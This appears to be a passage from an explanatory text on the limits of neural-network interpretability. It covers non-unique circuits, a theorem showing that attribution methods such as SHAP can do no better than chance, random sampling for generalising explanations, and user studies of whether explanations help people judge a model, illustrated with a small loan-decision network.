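In the loan network, there are eight ways to keep some hidden units and set the rest to 0. Four of them reproduce the bank's decision on all eight applicants: h1 alone, h1 with h2, h1 with h3, and all three. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves only h1, but in other networks, circuits can tie for smallest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units, A and B, which both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either of them is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the output, so the two circuits are equally small.

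In this example, intervening on single units shows which circuit is correct. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B. The circuit that contains only A would wrongly output 0, and the circuit with only B fails in the same way when B is set to 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every case.

#### Evidence from language models

A large language model has too many possible circuits for anyone to try them all. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same task. With so many possible circuits, some very different ones must produce almost the same output, and the small difference doesn't change the model's answer if that answer leads by a clear margin. The proof doesn't show how often researchers will find such circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and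 Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

Two recent papers reach different conclusions about whether such alternative circuits do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found circuits that looked different but did the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both findings can be true, because changing the inputs may produce a different kind of variation than changing the analysis. A researcher who finds two circuits therefore has to test whether they do the same thing.

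#### What a researcher can still report

If several circuits fit, the parts they share are safer to report than any one circuit. All four loan circuits contain h1, so the bank's decisions depend on h1 whichever circuit one prefers. With A and B, one can report that the output needs at least one of them. One can also report interventions for which all the surviving explanations predict the same result. A researcher who has found one circuit without searching for others can call it "a sufficient circuit", but not "the mechanism", and should state which checks it passed.

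Méloux and colleagues consider a looser standard, under which an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. The swap of "Texas" for "California" does well by that standard because it changed the answer as predicted, even if many other accounts of the model's remaining steps would also fit.

### From a contribution to a prediction about other inputs

People often read a positive contribution as a promise that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for many popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, neither conclusion is safe. Their theorem has three conditions:

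- The method is complete, like integrated gradients, and *linear*. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual one, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The networks under consideration are varied enough to include any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood combined with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

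Now take any two behaviours near the input, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. For any test that looks only at the contribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

*Sensitivity* is the chance of reporting a fall when there is one, and *specificity* is the chance of not reporting a fall when the output rises. Each is calculated for the network that makes it lowest. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the test is not guaranteed to do better than chance.

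Three small networks with one input show why. The actual input is 1 and the baseline is 0:

| Network | Contribution of x | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ReLU(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

All three outputs are 0 at the baseline, so by completeness the contribution must be 0.5 each time. But a small increase in x raises the first output, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input, the function can be changed further away to give the contribution any desired value. If there are more features, the network can ignore them, and linearity ensures that they don't affect the result.

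The theorem concerns the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well contributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

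#### Ask the network instead

The same paper offers a way forward, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the network on inputs that answer it. Suppose the question is whether the output ever moves away from 0 by at least ε as a feature varies over a range of width δ, and that the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. If there is such a movement, the output must be different from 0 over a stretch of about 2ε/L. A random value from the range has a good chance of landing there, and with n tries,

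sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The specificity is 1, because the test can't give a false alarm when the output never changes. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each try has a 40% chance of detecting a change, so five tries detect it about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

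An applicant's question often takes much less computation to answer. "Would I get the loan if I cleared my arrears?" takes one run of the loan network. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't cover MAttr for a related reason, since MAttr optimises a task the user has chosen and its scores don't have to add up to anything. They are right that the theorem doesn't cover it, but the chosen task may still not match what the user wants to know.

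### From many explanations to the whole network

Explanations of individual predictions, even a hundred of them, may not hold for the network as a whole. Suppose a researcher explains the decisions for the four loan applicants who have exactly one bad mark. In every case, removing the mark would lead to approval. The researcher might conclude that removing any one bad mark gets an applicant the loan, but this is false for the two applicants who have two bad marks.

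Four correct explanations led to a false generalisation because the researcher's sample left out the cases that mattered. Generalising to other inputs requires defining a population and sampling from it at random. If a pattern then holds for all 100 explained inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails for no more than about 3% of the population, since a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one exception. The exceptions can still include the cases that cause the most harm. If 1% of applicants had two bad marks, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about 82% of the time.

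Many published examples, including the attribution graphs, aren't random samples, so they can't show how common a mechanism is. *Certified Circuits* notes that an explanation can look faithful on the inputs researchers used to find it but fail on others, so it should be tested on new inputs.

Averaging the contributions doesn't solve the problem. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the average contributions over all eight loan applicants are 0.375 for each bad mark and −0.2 for steady income. They add up to the average score of 0.55, but you can't tell from them that a second bad mark adds nothing. You would have to look at combinations of features or test a proposed rule on random applicants to find that out.

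### Whether explanations help people judge a model

An explanation that passes the technical checks may still not help its reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports mixed evidence from earlier user studies. Explanations sometimes stop people from relying too much on an AI system, but in several studies they increased reliance whether the system was right or wrong.

A comparison with fake explanations helps separate these effects. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier controlled studies in which people made decisions with help from an AI system. In one, participants had to spot deceptive texts. Some saw similar examples, others a heat map of the words LIME scored as important, and others a heat map that highlighted words at random. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved participants' decisions. The random heat map contained no information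 about the model's reasons, so that group can't have improved by understanding them. In the other study, on whether texts were positive or negative, explanations helped little. The reanalysis suggests this was because they contained hardly any useful information that participants didn't already have.

Both studies measured how well people did the task, not how well they understood the model. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, came closer to testing understanding. They gave 18 computer science students heat maps and circuit graphs for a language model, along with plain-language explanations written by another model. The students then answered multiple-choice questions, and even the novices got 95% right. But there was no comparison group without the explanations, so the students might have done as well without them. Experience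 had no significant effect on the scores, but with so few students and nearly all the answers correct, an effect would have been hard to detect.

A better test is to ask people to predict the model's decisions. *CoAX* (2026) used this task with 335 participants, who were shown no explanation, the importance of each feature, or contributions. The study was designed to model how people reason from explanations, not to compare the three groups directly. A study that compared them could add a group with random explanations and ask about changed inputs, such as a loan applicant who has cleared the arrears.
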